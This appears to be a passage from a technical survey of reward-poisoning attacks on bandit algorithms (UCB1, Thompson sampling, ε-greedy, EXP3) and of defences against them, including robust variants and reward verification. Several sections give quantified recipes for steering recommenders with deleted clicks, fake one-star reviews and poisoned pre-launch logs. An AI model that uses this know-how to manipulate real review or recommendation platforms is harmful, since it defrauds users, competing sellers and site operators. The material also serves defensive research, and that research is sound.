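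UCB1 fails because it compares averages from different periods. With a gap of 0.1, the better of two arms gives a reward of 1 in the good phases and 0.1 in the bad ones, while the other gives 0.9 and 0. Suppose both averages are near 0.5 at the end of a bad phase, and UCB1 is playing the worse arm when the good phase begins. This arm now gives 0.9, so its average rises and UCB1 keeps playing it. The better arm would give 1, but its average still reflects the bad phase, and after a thousand trials its bonus is far too small to make up the difference. UCB1 can therefore lose 0.1 per round until the phase ends. Since the phases keep growing, the latest one always makes up about 37.5% of all rounds so far, and a mistake that lasts a whole phase adds regret proportional to T.

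### Bad luck and slightly wrong assumptions

A misleading start can also happen by chance. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms, such as Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, whose expected regret on unmanipulated data matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including the constant factor. KL-UCB refines UCB1 by computing narrower confidence bounds from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions.

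Fan and Glynn prove that for many reward distributions, including the normal distribution, the probability that such an algorithm's regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. Regret proportional to T therefore has a probability of about 1/T. This is rare, but far more likely than if the probability fell exponentially with x. If it were much more likely, the average regret would exceed the logarithmic rate.

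In their proof, the cause is a run of unusually low early rewards from the best arm. About log T of them are enough to make the algorithm neglect that arm for most of the game. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, so a run of about log T has probability roughly equal to a power of 1/T. Overrating an inferior arm for equally long would take a number of lucky rewards proportional to T, which is far less likely.

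In the example with arms A and B, KL-UCB's index for A in round t is 1 − t^(−1/N) after N zeros and no ones. At t = 1,000,000, 20 zeros are enough to bring this index below 0.5, compared with 111 for UCB1. Without manipulation, an arm with a mean of 0.6 starts with 20 zeros about once in 91 million runs. For rewards of 0 or 1, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a probability of about x^(−1.32) for these two means, somewhat better than 1/x. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to algorithms that assume only that rewards are bounded, and shows that this class of rewards lacks the property behind the 1/x law. But for any of the reward families that Fan and Glynn consider, the exponent approaches −1 when the two best arms have nearly equal means.

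Bad luck alone is thus a minor concern in this example, but it matters more if the algorithm's assumptions are slightly wrong. Fan and Glynn show that if KL-UCB is designed for normally distributed rewards with variance σ² but the true variance is σ₀², the probability of regret above x is about x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is twice the assumed one, expected regret grows at least about as fast as √T instead of log T, and if it is four times as large, at least about as fast as T^(3/4). The same holds for Thompson sampling. In simulations with mean rewards of 0.1 and 0, the frequency with which KL-UCB chose the worse arm in at least 80% of rounds followed this prediction.

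Correlated rewards have a similar effect. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, rewards are 0 or 1 and the best arm has a mean of 0.8, but its rewards come in streaks. Its next reward is 1 with probability 0.875 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0. With a gap of 0.1 to the second-best arm, the exponent drops from 1.34 for independent rewards to 0.58, so expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.42. This is consistent with the remark that UCB1 can do without full independence, which applies only when the next reward has mean μ regardless of the past. Here the mean of the next reward depends on the previous one.

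Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. Multiplying exploration by 1 + b multiplies both the exponent and the expected regret by 1 + b. An algorithm that assumes normal rewards then keeps its logarithmic regret as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one. UCB1 explores considerably more than KL-UCB, so it takes 111 zeros to mislead it instead of 20. But extra exploration is weak protection against an attacker, who needs only 1 + b times as many false rewards.

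### Whether determinism is to blame

Some researchers have blamed UCB1's weakness on its lack of randomness. Lykouris and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of KL-UCB and related algorithms to "their deterministic nature", which lets an adversary predict the next arm and corrupt the best arm just when the algorithm is about to choose it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) likewise suggests that UCB may be the easiest algorithm to exploit, compared with randomised ones such as ε-greedy, which usually chooses the arm with the highest average but sometimes picks one at random.

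Determinism does not seem to be the main cause, because Thompson sampling is randomised and holds up no better. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, explain that it treats false rewards as genuine when it updates its distributions, so it underrates the best arm and rarely selects it. In the version they study, an arm with k rewards has a normal distribution with variance 1/(k + 1), centred on the sum of those rewards divided by k + 1. If all of A's rewards are zero, this algorithm chooses A only about 75 times in a million rounds, compared with 109 for UCB1. Randomness helps little because after 73 zeros the chance that A's draw exceeds 0.5 is less than one in 100,000. Jun and colleagues prove that an attacker can also force ε-greedy, like UCB, onto a chosen arm by altering rewards by a total amount that grows only logarithmically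 with time.

An algorithm can also resist false rewards without randomness. If active arm elimination is given an upper limit C on the total corruption, it can add C/n to the half-width of each confidence interval, since false rewards totalling C cannot shift an average of n rewards by more than that. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this deterministic version never removes the best arm. Its regret is of order (log(KT/δ) + C)/Δ, summed over the inferior arms. Xu and colleagues repair Thompson sampling similarly, raising the centre of each arm's distribution by C/(k + 1). Both repaired algorithms keep testing an apparently bad arm until false rewards alone can no longer explain its low average.

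UCB1's determinism helps an attacker who must fix all the rewards in advance. If the attacker knows the clean rewards, they need to set A's reward to zero only in the roughly 109 rounds when UCB1 will choose A. A's reward still averages 0.6 in all the other rounds, so A remains the better arm even in the altered sequence, and UCB1's regret on that sequence is also about 100,000. EXP3's pseudo-regret on the same sequence is at most 1,665. With Thompson sampling, the attacker cannot know the rounds beforehand and has to see each choice before changing its reward.

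## What it costs to force UCB onto a chosen arm

An attacker who wants a particular arm chosen must make that arm look better than all the others. Jun and colleagues call such an attack successful if the algorithm chooses the target arm in all but o(T) rounds and the attack cost is also o(T). Here o(T) means any quantity that grows more slowly than T, such as log T or √T. Over a long horizon, the algorithm therefore chooses the target arm in almost every round, while the average attack cost per round approaches zero. In the basic model, the attacker can change the reward from whichever arm the algorithm chooses to any number.

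### Why attackers lower the other arms

Arms A and B again have means of 0.6 and 0.5, and B is the target. The attacker can put B ahead by 0.1 by subtracting 0.2 from every reward from A. With a gap of 0.1, UCB1 chooses A about 2,500 times in a million rounds, so the changes to the rewards total about 500. Adding 0.2 to every reward from B creates the same gap, but if this works, the algorithm chooses B in almost every round, and the changes total about 200,000.

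An attacker who knows all the means can do this with any number of arms. Whenever the algorithm chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker subtracts that arm's lead over the target plus a small margin ε. The algorithm then faces an ordinary stochastic problem in which the target is the best arm. If its regret is logarithmic, it chooses the other arms only about log T times, and the total cost is of order log T times the sum of the leads and margins. The algorithm's own guarantee makes the attack cheap, and the argument does not depend on UCB. (The next section applies the same idea to EXP3.)

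An attacker who doesn't know the arms' mean rewards could guess a fixed amount A and subtract it from the rewards of every arm except the target. Jun and colleagues prove that this works only if A exceeds the largest gap by which another arm's mean beats the target's. In their 10,000-round test with two arms whose means differed by 1, subtracting 1.2 made the algorithm choose the target in nearly every round, but subtracting 0.8 left the other arm ahead by 0.2. A guess that is far too high works, but it subtracts more than necessary.

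### Attacking UCB without knowing the means

The attacker sees the clean rewards and can estimate the means from them. Jun and colleagues use this against a version of UCB for rewards with noise level σ, which for normally distributed rewards is the standard deviation. After N trials, an arm's bonus in this version is 3σ√(ln t / N). When UCB chooses an arm i other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by just enough to ensure that

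observed average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(n) − Δ₀

Here n is the number of rewards from the target so far, and Δ₀ is a margin that the attacker sets. The term β is a confidence width:

β(n) = √((2σ²/n) ln(π²Kn²/(3δ)))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's clean average always stays within its β of the arm's true mean. The attacker subtracts 2β because the target's average may be β too high now and β too low later. Arm i therefore stays at least Δ₀ behind the target until UCB chooses arm i again.

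UCB can return to arm i only when the arm's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires N to be below 9σ² ln t / Δ₀². Jun and colleagues conclude that UCB chooses each of the other arms at most

2 + 9σ² ln T / Δ₀²

times. With two arms, Δ₀ = σ and a million rounds, this is about 126, whatever the gap between the arms. For a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their bound on the attack cost is about 163. Of this, 139 covers the gap and the margin, and 24 allows for errors in the estimated means. In return, the algorithm loses a reward of 1 in nearly every round, or almost a million in total.

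In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB chose the target arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack. Most of the manipulation came near the beginning, when the first false rewards lowered the other arm's average so much that UCB avoided it for a long time. With larger margins, the attack needed less manipulation.

Jun and colleagues attacked ε-greedy in a similar way. The attacker cannot influence the rounds in which ε-greedy picks an arm at random, but if the probability of a random pick falls in proportion to 1/t, only about log T of the T rounds are random. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the attack made ε-greedy choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

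These attacks are designed for a known algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) gives one that works against any algorithm with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker does not know which is in use. The attacker uses the clean averages to compute an upper confidence bound on how far the arm just pulled leads the target, then subtracts that bound from the reward. The bound is too high at first and tightens as data comes in. The cost is again of order log T. In simulations with two arms and 100,000 rounds, this attack cost slightly more than Jun and colleagues' method against ε-greedy and much more against UCB. Jun and colleagues' method needs less manipulation against UCB because UCB goes a long time without pulling an arm after a single very bad reward.

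### A handful of very large lies

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an attacker can take this much further. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes the simplest case, in which the horizon T is known. While UCB tries each arm for the first time, the attacker lowers the reward of every arm except the target to a little more than 3σ√(ln T) below the target's. After one trial, an arm's bonus is at most 3σ√(ln T), so UCB does not choose it again before the end. The attacker needs only one false reward for each of these arms, and the total reduction in rewards grows only with √(log T).

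Jun and colleagues had also found a √(log T) attack for a known horizon, but left open whether one exists when the attacker does not know T. Zuo's attack works without T by increasing the margin exponentially, to 3σe^N after N trials of an arm. After about ½ ln ln T trials, the margin exceeds any bonus UCB can give the arm by round T. For a million rounds this is 1.3 trials, and in the simulations UCB chose the other arm at most twice. The table gives the average attack costs for two arms and a million rounds.

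| Noise σ | Gap | Jun et al.'s attack on UCB | √(log T) attack on UCB | √(log T) attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 367.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

No attack on this version of UCB can succeed at a much lower cost. Zuo proves that if the cost is of a lower order than σ√(log T), then for large T, with probability 0.9, UCB still chooses the better of two arms in more than 1/26 of the rounds. The cost of attacking Thompson sampling has a lower bound of the same order. Attacking ε-greedy requires a cost of order log T, because ε-greedy keeps picking arms at random, however low their averages are, and the attacker has to offset the genuine reward from each of these picks.

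### When rewards have a minimum and a maximum

The √(log T) attack requires reporting extreme rewards. With σ = 0.1, means of 1 and 0, and a million rounds, the better arm's first reward must drop from about 1 to below −1.1. That is 21 standard deviations below the arm's mean, and even a crude check for outliers would catch it. The attack cost does not reflect how conspicuous the change is, because one change of 2 counts the same as a hundred changes of 0.02. A reward of −1.1 is also impossible where rewards are clicks or star ratings.

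Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study the same attacker when all observed rewards must lie between 0 and 1. They prove that UCB then tries every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it observes, once t is large enough (about 13,000 for two arms). In their version, an arm with fewer than ln t trials has a bonus of more than 2.8. No average can exceed 1, so other arms cannot keep a higher upper confidence bound for long. Because UCB keeps trying every arm, an attack whose total cost grows more slowly than log T leaves UCB's regret sublinear.

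An attack of order log T does succeed if the attacker replaces every reward from the other arms with 0, as in the example with 111 false rewards. The attacker needs no estimates, but may have to change more rewards as the target's mean μ approaches 0, because UCB1 may try each of the other arms up to about 2 ln T / μ² times. If article A has a click rate of 6% and the target B has one of 5%, UCB1 may show A about 11,000 times in a million visits. The attacker then has to delete about 660 clicks, which is more than in the earlier example but still very few compared with the roughly 50,000 the site collects.

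### Adding fake records

Even with bounded rewards, this attacker can overwrite any genuine reward. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody can rewrite the ratings that thousands of real customers leave on a restaurant site. An attacker can, however, register fake accounts and post reviews. An attacker with fake accounts cannot remove the genuine ratings, but gains the ability to rate any restaurant, including ones that the algorithm did not just recommend.

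In this model, the attacker adds fake records, each consisting of an arm and a permissible reward, and the algorithm treats them like real ones. The attack succeeds if the algorithm chooses the target arm in almost all genuine rounds and the attacker adds only o(T) fake records. Against UCB, the attacker waits until the algorithm has chosen a non-target arm ln T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a parameter the attacker sets. The attacker then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to bring that arm's average clearly below the target's. Each fake record also counts as a trial, which shrinks the arm's bonus. With high probability, UCB does not return to the arm before round T.

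The number of fake records per arm is of order log T, provided that the target's mean is clearly above the lowest possible reward. Otherwise, even a large number of one-star reviews cannot bring a competitor's average far enough below the target's. Adding many fake records at once might also attract attention, so Zeng and colleagues designed a second attack that adds only small batches with waiting periods in between and uses the same order of fake records.

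They tested both attacks on ten films from the MovieLens ratings dataset, with the least popular film as the target. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target 99.68% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 0.32% came from the waiting phase, in which UCB chose each of the nine other films 346 times. When the attacker added the same fake records at random times, UCB chose the target 0.02% of the time. By the time most of these records arrived, UCB had probably collected so many genuine ratings of the popular films that the fake ones made little difference.

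The model assumes that an arm receives genuine feedback only when the algorithm chooses it, but people also find restaurants without a recommendation and then rate them. These ratings dilute the fake records too, and if they keep coming in at a steady rate, the attacker may need a number of fake records proportional to T. The analysis also leaves out the filters, audits and user identities that a real review site would have.

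### Poisoning the data before launch

Some attackers can reach only stored data. Liu and Shroff consider a news site that collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night, so an attacker can alter the day's rewards before the update. Standard software can find the smallest changes that make the algorithm choose the target next, because this is a convex optimisation problem. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials, each with five arms and 1,000 stored rounds. Measured by the square root of the sum of squares, the changes were less than 2% of the size of the original rewards for UCB, 5% for Thompson sampling and 10% for ε-greedy. But the attack aims to control only the next choice, and genuine data collected later may undo it.

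*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a much more demanding attack. Many companies start a bandit algorithm with historical data. The attacker adds fake records to this data before launch, can do nothing afterwards, and wants UCB to choose the target arm in every later round. The cost of the attack is the number of fake records.

There are two ways to use them. Bad ratings for a competitor lower its average and shrink its bonus, and both effects last as long as UCB stays away from it. Good ratings for the target raise its average, but genuine ratings dilute them in every round. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target's true mean is almost 0. To keep its average at ρ or higher until round T, the attacker needs about Tρ good ratings. Each of the K − 1 competitors then needs enough bad ratings to bring its bonus below ρ, or about 9σ² ln T / ρ². The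 total is about

Tρ + 9σ²(K − 1) ln T / ρ²

A higher ρ makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Their sum is lowest at ρ = (18σ²(K − 1) ln T / T)^(1/3), where the first term is twice the second and the sum is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). For ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the best ρ is about 0.08. The attacker then needs about 82,000 good ratings for the target and 4,600 bad ones for each competitor. The total is about 124,000, or an eighth of the number of rounds, and this share shrinks as T grows.

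If the target's mean is clearly above the minimum, its genuine ratings keep its average up, so on the order of K log T fake records are enough. At a mean of 0.5, the same formula gives about 124 bad ratings per competitor.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that no attack of this kind can have a lower order of cost in either case. When the target's mean is very close to the minimum, any attack with nearly the lowest possible cost must use about two thirds of its records to promote the target. Raising the target was wasteful for an attacker who alters rewards round by round, but it is not always wasteful here. Its cost is still proportional to T, but the attacker needs to raise the target only slightly, and by less as the horizon grows. This fits research, cited by Zeng and colleagues, on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return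 for five-star reviews.

The target in the test was the film *Glitter*, which had 11 good ratings out of 669. UCB chose it in every round after launch, in every run. Bad ratings alone would not have worked, because bringing a competitor's bonus below *Glitter*'s mean of 0.016 takes about 115,000 records, and nine competitors would need more records than there are rounds. When an attack only lowered the rewards of other films whenever UCB chose them, UCB still chose those films in nearly half of a million rounds. The theory assumes that the log contains few genuine records and that the company trusts all of them. A large log would be harder to shift, but it would also shrink the competitors' bonuses, so it is unclear whether the attack would need more manipulation overall.

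### Exploring at a constant rate

Against an attacker who sees each choice and can alter its reward, no algorithm can keep regret sublinear for every attack cost that is o(T). Zuo therefore sets a more modest goal, a fraction 1 − ε of the best possible reward. The *smoothed response* reaches it by choosing the arm with the highest average reward, except that it chooses each other arm with a small constant probability. Every arm then gets a number of trials proportional to T, so false rewards totalling o(T) eventually stop mattering.

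If the algorithm chooses between arms A and B and tries the one that looks worse with probability 1%, it does so about 10,000 times in a million rounds. To keep A's average below B's, the attacker must remove at least 0.1 of reward per trial of A, or about 1,000 in total, compared with 65 against UCB1. An attacker who removes only 65 can mislead the algorithm for about 65,000 rounds and cause regret of roughly 6,500 instead of 100,000.

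The drawback is that the algorithm never stops exploring. Without any attack, its regret in this example is about 1,000, four times that of UCB1, and it grows in proportion to T. Zuo's other defence, the *quantal response*, explores more selectively, giving an arm a higher probability the closer its average is to the best one. In simulations of both defences, more exploration led to faster recovery from an attack but lower rewards afterwards. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, instead presents algorithms designed around an attack budget, which may or may not be given to the algorithm.

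### Checking some of the rewards

A site may be able to verify individual rewards, for example by auditing them or fetching them over a secure channel. This is expensive, but Rangi and colleagues show that on the order of log T checks are enough for logarithmic regret, however much the attacker alters the unverified rewards. No algorithm can achieve this with a lower order of checks.

Rangi and colleagues' simplest method tries the arms using checked rewards until one is clearly the best, then stays with that arm. Because the choice depends only on checked rewards, false ones cannot influence it. For a gap Δ of 0.1 and a horizon T of a million rounds, the method needs about log T / Δ² = 1,400 checks, ignoring constants. If the gap is tiny, the method may still be exploring when the horizon ends. Their UCB-like version avoids this problem.

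A fixed budget of B checks gives less protection. If B grows more slowly than T and the attacker has no limit, Rangi and colleagues prove that full recovery is impossible. This is probably because B checked rewards cannot separate arms whose means differ by less than about 1/√B, and playing the worse of two such arms in every round adds regret of up to T/√B. Against an attacker who must alter rewards before seeing which arm the algorithm draws, they achieve regret of about the smaller of T/√B and the total corruption, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, T/√B is 10,000. They leave open whether an algorithm with a fixed budget of checks can do as well when the attacker sees the arm first.

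## Why low regret does not stop an attacker from choosing EXP3's arm

The attacks on UCB work because it soon stops testing an arm that looks bad. EXP3 draws its arms at random, and its regret guarantee holds for every sequence of losses, but it can be attacked too. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, prove that an attacker can make EXP3, or any other algorithm with sublinear regret, choose a target arm in almost every round, while the total change to the losses grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The attack works because the regret guarantee also holds for the losses the attacker has altered.

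### The attack and the argument behind it

In Ma and Zhou's model, the environment fixes a loss between 0 and 1 for every arm in every round before play starts. In each round, the algorithm chooses an arm, and the attacker sees the arm and its loss and can replace that loss with any number between 0 and 1. The attacker doesn't know the losses in advance or which algorithm is in use, but it does know a limit on how fast the algorithm's regret grows. In the simplest version of the attack, it leaves the target arm's loss unchanged and replaces the loss of any other chosen arm with 1.

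The argument has four steps:

1. The algorithm receives only altered losses, so it behaves exactly as it would in an environment that really produced them.
2. Its regret in that environment is low.
3. The target is the best arm in that environment.
4. The algorithm therefore chooses the target in almost every round, and the attacker pays only in the few other rounds.

Suppose the target's clean loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, where ρ is some fixed positive number. Each choice of another arm then adds at least ρ to the regret on the altered losses. If that regret is at most MT^α, where M is a constant and α is 1/2 for EXP3, then

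ρ × (expected number of rounds with another arm) ≤ MT^α

The algorithm therefore chooses the other arms at most MT^α/ρ times on average. No single change exceeds 1, so the expected total of the changes has the same limit. For two arms and a million rounds, EXP3's regret bound is 1,665. If the target always has a loss of 0.5, then on average EXP3 chooses the other arm at most 3,330 times and the changes total at most 3,330. An algorithm with a lower regret bound would take less total change to control and would choose the target even more often.

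### Where the argument could fail

The first step holds because a bandit algorithm's choices depend only on its own random draws and the losses it receives. The step fails if the algorithm has another source of information, such as the checked rewards that Rangi and colleagues propose. The people running a site might also notice that only one article ever gets clicks, but EXP3 does not test for this.

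EXP3's guarantee requires the adversary to fix each round's losses before EXP3 draws its arm, and this attacker acts after the draw. But the attacker's rule gives every arm an altered loss that does not depend on which arm EXP3 draws, so importance weighting still estimates those losses correctly on average. The attacker needs the target's clean loss only when EXP3 chooses the target, which is when the attacker can see it. Random draws protect EXP3 from an adversary who has to predict them, but this attacker sees the arm before altering the loss. Wang and colleagues give the same reason why randomisation fails as a defence.

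The third step is the most restrictive because it requires the target's loss to stay below 1 − ρ in every round. If the target's loss were 1 throughout the second half, all arms would have the same loss there, and those rounds would not lead the algorithm to prefer the target. When the rewards are clicks, even a popular article breaks this condition on most visits, because each visit without a click is a loss of 1.

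If clicks are independent draws, however, an average lead is enough. Suppose the target article has a click rate of 5% and its competitor 6%. If the attacker deletes all the competitor's clicks, the target leads by 0.05 on average, so EXP3 shows the competitor at most 1,665/0.05 = 33,300 times in a million visits. The attacker has to delete at most about 2,000 clicks, compared with about 660 against UCB1.

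### When the target always has the highest loss

If the target's loss is 1 in every round, raising the other arms' losses can at most make them tie with the target. The attacker must also lower the target's loss, which means changing losses even in rounds when the algorithm chooses the target. The fourth step of the argument then does not hold as written.

Ma and Zhou's solution is to give the target a lead that shrinks over time. The other arms again get a loss of 1, and in round t the target gets

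min(1 − t^(α+ε−1), clean loss)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the attacker chooses. For EXP3 and ε = 1/4, the target leads by at least t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000.

A larger ε gives the target a larger lead, so the algorithm chooses the other arms less often, but the attacker pays more each time it chooses the target. The lead is smallest in the last round, at T^(α+ε−1). Dividing the regret bound by it limits the choices of other arms to order T^(1−ε). The payments for the target add up to order T^(α+ε). The two are of the same order when ε = (1 − α)/2, and the total cost is then of order

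T^((1+α)/2)

which is T^(3/4) for EXP3 and still sublinear.

The attacker does not need to know beforehand how bad the target is. If its loss is within ρ of the maximum in only τ rounds, the same attack costs at most

ρ^(−1/(1−α−ε)) + τ + MT^α/ρ

For ρ = 0.5, α = 1/2 and ε = 1/4, the first term is only 16. The attacker therefore needs little more manipulation for a target that is usually acceptable than for one that is always acceptable.

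The attacker has to manipulate more when the target arm has almost no genuine reward, because they must promote that arm as well as suppress the others. The same is true of Zeng and colleagues' attack on UCB before launch.

### How cheap an attack can be

Ma and Zhou also prove a lower bound. Any attack that works against all algorithms with regret of order T^α must change the losses by a total of at least order T^α against some of them, even when the target arm's loss is well below 1. Their example is EXP3 with a learning rate η proportional to T^(−α).

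The proof tracks the probability p of an arm that the attacker wants EXP3 to abandon. If EXP3 draws this arm and observes a loss ℓ, it multiplies the arm's weight by e^(−ηℓ/p), which lowers p by at most ηℓ. EXP3 draws the arm with probability p, so the average fall in p per round is at most ηpℓ, which is η times the expected loss from this arm in that round.

With two arms, p starts at 1/2, and the arm must produce a total loss of about 1/(2η) before p gets close to zero. If the arm's clean loss is always 0, the attacker has to supply all of that loss. At the recommended learning rate for a million rounds, the total is about 600, compared with the upper limit of 3,330 when the target's loss is 0.5. The calculation does not depend on what the attacker knows, so it also applies to an attacker who knows that the algorithm is EXP3.

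In the easy case, the upper and lower bounds on the total change an attacker must make to the losses have the same order. But when the target arm always has the maximum loss, the best known attack on EXP3 requires a total change of order T^(3/4), while the lower bound is of order √T. Ignoring constants, these are about 31,600 and 1,000 for a million rounds. Ma and Zhou leave open which is closer to the minimum needed.

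### Tests on EXP3 and ExpRb

Ma and Zhou tested the attacks on two arms for up to a million rounds, averaging over ten runs. The non-target arm always had a loss of 0. The target had a loss of 0.5 in the easy case and 1 in the hard case. They attacked EXP3 and ExpRb, a version of EXP3 that Lin Yang and colleagues designed to tolerate altered losses up to a preset budget. The table shows the results for a million rounds, with ε = 0.25 in the hard case.

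| Algorithm | Easy case: target chosen | Attack cost | Hard case: target chosen | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3, no attack | 1.5% | – | 0.8% | – |
| EXP3 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 92.4% | 114,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.5 (1,000) | 98.3% | 17,300 | 89.7% | 140,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.7 (about 15,800) | 89.7% | 103,000 | 66.5% | 362,000 |
| ExpRb, budget T^0.9 (about 251,000) | 63.2% | 368,000 | 50.7% | 515,000 |

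The easy case illustrates the first step of the argument well. Without an attack, EXP3 chose the worse arm about 14,500 times. Under attack, the clean losses of 0.5 and 0 became 0.5 and 1, which reverses the order of the arms but leaves the gap at 0.5. EXP3 then chose the non-target arm about 14,500 times. Its regret on the losses it observed was about 7,250 in both cases, even though it had settled on opposite arms. (This is more than the bound of 1,665, so Ma and Zhou probably did not use the recommended learning rate.)

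The attack cost per round also fell as the horizon grew. At 1,000 rounds, it was 0.19 per round, and EXP3 chose the target 81.5% of the time. At a million rounds, it was less than 0.02 per round. From 100,000 rounds to a million, the total cost rose about fourfold, somewhat faster than √T.

In the hard case, about 76,000 of the total attack cost came from rounds in which EXP3 chose the other arm. Most of the remaining 38,000 or so came from lowering the target's loss. Raising ε to 0.4 made EXP3 choose the target 98.1% of the time but also increased the attack cost, as the theory predicts.

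ExpRb resists the attack better when it assumes a larger attack budget, but the attacker exceeded the assumed budget in every run. ExpRb's guarantee therefore did not apply, so the results do not contradict it. They show how ExpRb fares against an attacker with no fixed budget. With the largest assumed budget, ExpRb chose the hard target in 50.7% of rounds, barely more than the 50% expected from a coin toss. This suggests that it had learned very little from the altered losses, and it would probably also learn slowly from unaltered ones.

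### The cost of an attack and the victim's own regret

The total manipulation an attack needs is roughly equal to the regret the algorithm would have had anyway. In the easy case, the attacker has to act in at most as many rounds as the algorithm's regret divided by the target's lead. Jun and colleagues had already shown this for algorithms with logarithmic regret. The manipulation needed is therefore of order log T for UCB and √T for EXP3.

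In the earlier examples, arms A and B had mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and an attacker who set all of A's rewards to zero for a million rounds removed a total reward of 65 against UCB1. Under the same attack, EXP3 chooses A about 1,700 times if the noise in its estimates is ignored, so the attacker removes about 1,000, roughly 15 times as much. The clean regret is close to 100,000 for both algorithms. Over a hundred million rounds, the total removed would rise to about 88 for UCB1 and 10,000 for EXP3, so even against EXP3 the attacker would remove less reward per round.

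Regret, however, is only a rough guide to how much an attacker must change the rewards in total. When observed rewards have no minimum, Zuo's attack on UCB needs a total change of only about √(log T), which is less than the algorithm's regret. If the target arm has the maximum loss, the attacker needs a total change larger than the regret. The argument does not apply to an algorithm that explores at a constant rate, because its regret is already proportional to T.

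Wang and colleagues use this link to derive a limit on all algorithms. If an algorithm has regret R without an attack, some attack with a cost of order R gives it linear regret. Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every attack cost C, without knowing C in advance. At C = T^α, the regret can be of order T, so β must be at least 1/α. An algorithm with regret of order √T without an attack therefore cannot guarantee that an attack adds less than order C² to its regret. Over a million rounds, C² reaches T when C is only 1,000. Withstanding larger attacks requires accepting higher regret when there is no attack.

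### Promoting an arm without raising regret

An attacker does not always need to cause high regret to make EXP3 choose a particular arm. In one of Ma and Zhou's examples, arm 1 has a loss of 1 − 1/√T in every round and arm 2 has a loss of 1. Over a million rounds, arm 1's loss is 0.999 per round, so an algorithm that always chooses arm 2 has a total regret of 1,000. EXP3's regret bound is 1,665, which does not rule out choosing the worse arm in every round.

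With stochastic rewards and a fixed gap, an algorithm that chooses a worse arm in almost every round has regret linear in T. An attacker therefore cannot make an algorithm with sublinear clean regret do this. The example shows that this does not hold for adversarial rewards, where the gap can shrink as T grows.

The attacker may also want to promote an arm that is only as good as the others. Ma and Zhou imagine two products with the same click rate, which a fair recommender would show equally often. If one seller gets the system to show only their product, the site loses no clicks and so has no regret, but the other seller loses half a million displays in a million visits. Low regret protects the party whose rewards the algorithm counts, in this case the site. Ma and Zhou leave open how to defend against an attacker who only wants to promote an arm.

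### The same argument in games

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) had earlier applied this argument to several learners playing a game with each other. An outsider changes the players' losses to make them choose a target combination of actions. The outsider leaves the losses for that combination unchanged and alters the others so that each player's target action is better by a fixed margin, whatever the other players do. If each player's regret is of order T^α, the players choose the target combination in all but order T^α of the T rounds, and the total change to the losses they receive is of the same order.

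Here each player's losses depend on the other players' actions, and those players react to earlier rounds, so the environment is adaptive. Ma and colleagues assume a bound on expected regret, such as EXP3.P's. A bound on pseudo-regret would be enough for this argument, because the target action is the best one on every run.

The outsider may mean well, for example by trying to get everyone to volunteer for a task that benefits the whole group. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023), a mediator pays players to move them to a better equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player gains by deviating alone. No fixed total budget is enough for every horizon T. In games where players move once per round, an average payment of order T^(−1/4) per round is enough, or order T^(3/4) in total. That total is of the same order as in Ma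 and Zhou's hard case, perhaps because the mediator also pays a small bonus for the desired action in most rounds.

### Opponents who set the rewards themselves

An opponent in a game can influence a learner without altering any feedback, because the opponent's moves determine the learner's rewards. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how much an opponent can gain this way. They compare this gain with the *Stackelberg value*, the most the opponent can get per round by publicly committing to fixed probabilities for its moves and letting the learner choose the best reply.

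Under mild conditions, the opponent can get almost this much from any learner with sublinear regret. The opponent slightly adjusts the probabilities it commits to, so that the desired reply is better for the learner than any other by a fixed margin. A learner with low regret then gives this reply in almost every round, just as EXP3 chooses an attacker's target because of its low regret.

The opponent can do even better against a *mean-based* learner, one that rarely chooses an action whose total reward so far is clearly lower than another's. Many learners are mean-based, including commonly used variants of EXP3. In the following game, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

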